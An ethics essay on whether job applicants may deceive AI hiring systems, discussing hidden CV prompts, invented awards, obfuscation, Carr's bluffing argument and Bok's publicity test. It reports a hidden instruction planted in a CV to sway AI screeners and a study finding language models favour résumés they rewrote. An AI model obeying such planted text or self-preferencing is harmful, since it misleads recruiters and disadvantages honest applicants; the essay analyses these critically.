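Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, hid a line in his CV describing himself as "exceptionally well qualified". He soon had five interview invitations, though one recruiter found the line and rejected him. HRreview's *Jobseekers use hidden AI prompts to trick recruitment systems* quotes his defence. Recruiters use AI to screen CVs, he said, so "if it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me."

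Taken literally, this would not justify everything Razak did. A recruiter who screens CVs with AI isn't deceiving anyone just by doing so, so the matching permission for applicants is only to use AI too, though that could still help them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Most of the models chose their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. That permission alone would have allowed Razak to have a model polish a truthful CV.

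Albert Carr made a stronger version of the argument in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the Harvard Business Review in 1968. He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. Carr argued that a false statement stops being a lie once everyone understands that nobody expects the truth. In one of his examples, a 58-year-old salesman loses his job in a trade that prefers young men, so he dyes his hair and gives his age as 45. Carr admitted that the stated age was untrue but did not consider the salesman blameworthy under the rules of the game.

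The argument depends on all the players knowing the rules, but in hiring the players disagree about them. Louis Taylor, the British recruiter who found a hidden instruction addressed to ChatGPT, told the New York Times that some managers consider the trick genius and others consider it deceitful. Natalie Park, who recruits for an e-commerce company, rejects anyone she catches. Rival applicants are players too, and those who list only real experience haven't agreed to compete against people who invent theirs. A government agency that promises to appoint on merit has told applicants not to expect such a game.

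Carr also distinguished bluffing from cheating. He called a player who marks the cards or keeps an ace up his sleeve a crook. The other players can allow for a bluff because they know bets may be misleading. An official who sees only a ranking can't allow for a false page, so planting one looks more like marking the cards than bluffing.

The salesman has a better excuse than the one Carr gave him. In December 1967, just before the article came out, Congress passed a law against age discrimination in employment. It didn't take effect until June 1968, but employers already had no good reason to reject him just for being 58. By hiding his age, he withheld only information they shouldn't have considered, whereas an applicant who invents an award misleads employers about something they would be right to consider.

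Some employers deceive applicants first, for example by advertising a job they have already promised to someone. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok granted that a liar may have little right to complain about being lied to, but pointed out that the lie can still hurt other people. The applicant may owe the agency's officials less honesty if the agency lied to her, but she still owes the tenth applicant as much as before.

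### When nobody will listen

An applicant may be honest, well qualified and unable to reach anyone who could see that. Mobley began to suspect that software was involved when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, as he recalled in an interview reported in Financial Express's *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. Employers can schedule emails, so the time proves little, but his suspicion is understandable. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who said some employers had wrongly told her she lacked a minimum requirement. If she is right, she was in the same position as the applicant in the correcting case before that applicant planted anything.

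Applying elsewhere doesn't always help. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real results from models made by pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments. Forty-two of its models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for every position.

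*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a partial reply. When firms share a ranking, the candidates one firm hires leave the pool, so someone it rejected may be near the top of the next firm's list. The paper also argues that a variety of algorithms might leave just as many people out of work, only different ones. If so, the people the shared algorithm leaves out are still worse off, but others get the jobs they miss, as in the agency's competition.

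A right to human review would remove much of this excuse, if the review could change the result. It would have to happen before the agency filled the post, and the reviewer would need the power to put an applicant back on the shortlist. The reviewer should also read her application before seeing her score. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

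European Union data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows them because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The White House budget office has told US agencies that use high-impact AI to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. But the Office of Personnel Management expects most AI that helps to evaluate applicants to fall outside the high-impact category, FedScoop reported. An applicant may therefore have no way to appeal a low score that an official has approved.

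She still wouldn't be entitled to invent an award. If nobody will hear her, she has a complaint against the agency, and the tenth applicant may have the same one. The false page doesn't get her heard either, because an official who invites her on the basis of it has learned nothing about what she can do, and she has to hide from him how she got the invitation.

### Hiding from a system

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend a different kind of deception in *Obfuscation* (2015). They use the word to mean adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. One of their examples is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped to create. It sends search engines random queries to make the user's own hard to identify. Shoppers can do something similar by swapping loyalty cards. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that people often can't refuse to be watched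 or find out what a company does with the data it collects, and that obfuscation gives them some protection. They take seriously the objections that it is dishonest, wastes resources and pollutes data that other people use.

Job applicants can have something to hide from a model too. One plaintiff suing Workday, a cancer survivor, alleges that hiring tools may infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. Suppose an applicant left one job in January 2022, had treatment, and started another that November. If she lists only the years, the gap doesn't show. She could instead invent a job to fill it.

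Both methods hide her illness, but the invented job also credits her with ten months of experience she doesn't have. Leaving out the months only stops the model from counting something it shouldn't. Her rank may rise either way, and someone else may lose an interview, so protecting herself isn't enough to justify either method. The justification depends on whether the person she displaces had a claim to the place. He had no claim if he was ahead of her only because the model penalised her for having cancer.

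The same reasoning rules out hiding things the agency is entitled to know. Suppose an applicant was dismissed from her last job for falsifying records, and she floods the web with pages about imaginary people who share her name so that the model can't identify which of them was dismissed. She is using Brunton and Nissenbaum's method to get a position of trust from people who would have good reason to refuse her. Unlike a TrackMeNot user, she would also be taking another applicant's place.

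### Presenting facts and inventing them

The form of a résumé can affect its score, so an honest applicant has good reason to care how a model will read hers. She may use the advertisement's terms for things she has done, put her main qualifications first and publish a clear page about a real award. In their experiment, Chen and Xiao accepted a rewritten résumé only if it kept the required facts and added no unsupported skills, and an applicant can check her own pages in the same way.

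The check can miss a misleading truth. Suppose a team of thirty won an award for a project on which the applicant worked for two weeks, and she publishes a page headed with her name and the words "award winner". She has made nothing up, but the model will probably credit her with far more than two weeks' work. To test whether she has gone too far, she can imagine that the official knew how big the team was and how long she stayed. If he would want to take the extra points back, she got them by deception. If she wrote "Worked for two weeks on a project that won a team award" instead, the model could still find it, and the official would have no reason to take points back.

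### Testing the excuses

Ethicists who allow some deception usually ask whether it was necessary, whether the good it did was proportionate to the wrong, and who was harmed. Bok added a test of publicity, in which the deceiver asks how a reasonable public would respond to her reasons if it took the point of view of the people she deceived. Bok thought consulting one's conscience wasn't enough, because liars tend to overrate their own reasons and overlook the harm they do.

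A deceiver can pass this test without announcing each deception. An agency could tell everyone that it sometimes checks its own filter by sending it invented applications, and the checks would still work. Most people would understand the reason for them.

In the correcting case, the harm to others is fairly easy to justify, since the person the applicant displaces held his place by mistake. Necessity is harder to show, because she could have rewritten her résumé in the terms the model looks for, published pages about her real work or asked an official to check her score. If she tried all of these and the agency ignored her, her case is much stronger, but proportion still counts against her, since the page may outlast the one competition she wanted to correct.

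Her greatest difficulty is with publicity, because she would have to defend a practice in which applicants invent evidence to make up the difference when they believe a model has underrated them. Rivals who also felt underrated would ask who had checked her estimate, and nobody had. If an independent review had confirmed it, she could answer them, but then she could send the review to the agency and wouldn't need the false page.

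An ordinary smear fails every test. The applicant can promote herself without lying about anyone, and the smear puts all the harm on a man who has done nothing to her. The case is harder if he has planted a false award himself and she invents a scandal to return him to the rank he deserves, because the ranking then comes out right and he can't fairly complain about her dishonesty. But she could have told the agency that the award was false, and her page accuses him of something he didn't do in front of people who have no interest in the competition.

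The applicant who leaves out the months of her treatment is easy to justify. She has few other ways to keep her illness from the model, she tells no lie, and she could defend the practice to almost anyone, including a rival who might need it himself one day. Carr's salesman is a less clear case because he lied. If employers in his trade would have asked about a missing date of birth, he couldn't have hidden his age just by leaving it out, which makes his lie easier to defend.

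### When the government's purpose is unjust

All of this assumes that the agency is filling a legitimate post under at least roughly fair rules. Suppose instead that the government wants to keep a religious minority out of public service, and the model searches the web for signs that an applicant belongs to that minority. A woman from the minority plants a web page that says she belongs to the majority's church.

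She is inventing a fact to gain a scarce post, and somebody drops out of the top ten, but he was there only because the rule excluded her. The officials can't complain that she took over their decision, because nobody is entitled to exclude applicants for their religion. She could explain herself to reasonable people, including any from the majority who imagined themselves in her place, though not to the government. An invented award would still be hard to excuse, because the agency may consider ability, even though it may not consider religion, and the award might displace another member of the minority who had hidden only her faith.

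The agency's work may itself be unjust. If the job is to draw up lists of families to deport because of their ethnicity, the public has no legitimate interest in a capable appointee, and no rival has a claim to a job that nobody should do. Someone who invents a career to get the job and deliberately lose the lists has much the same excuse as the householder who lies to the robot at the door. Even a smear might be defensible if it kept out a zealous candidate and nothing true would have done so. An applicant who invents a career for the salary and then draws up the lists has no excuse, and drawing up the lists is a worse wrong than the lie.

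These are extreme cases, and disapproving of the government isn't enough to put an applicant in one of them. Even if she thinks veterans' preference is a mistake, the veteran in tenth place still has the claim the rules gave him. The people waiting for the agency's decisions also still need someone who can do the job, however wasteful and badly run she thinks the agency is.
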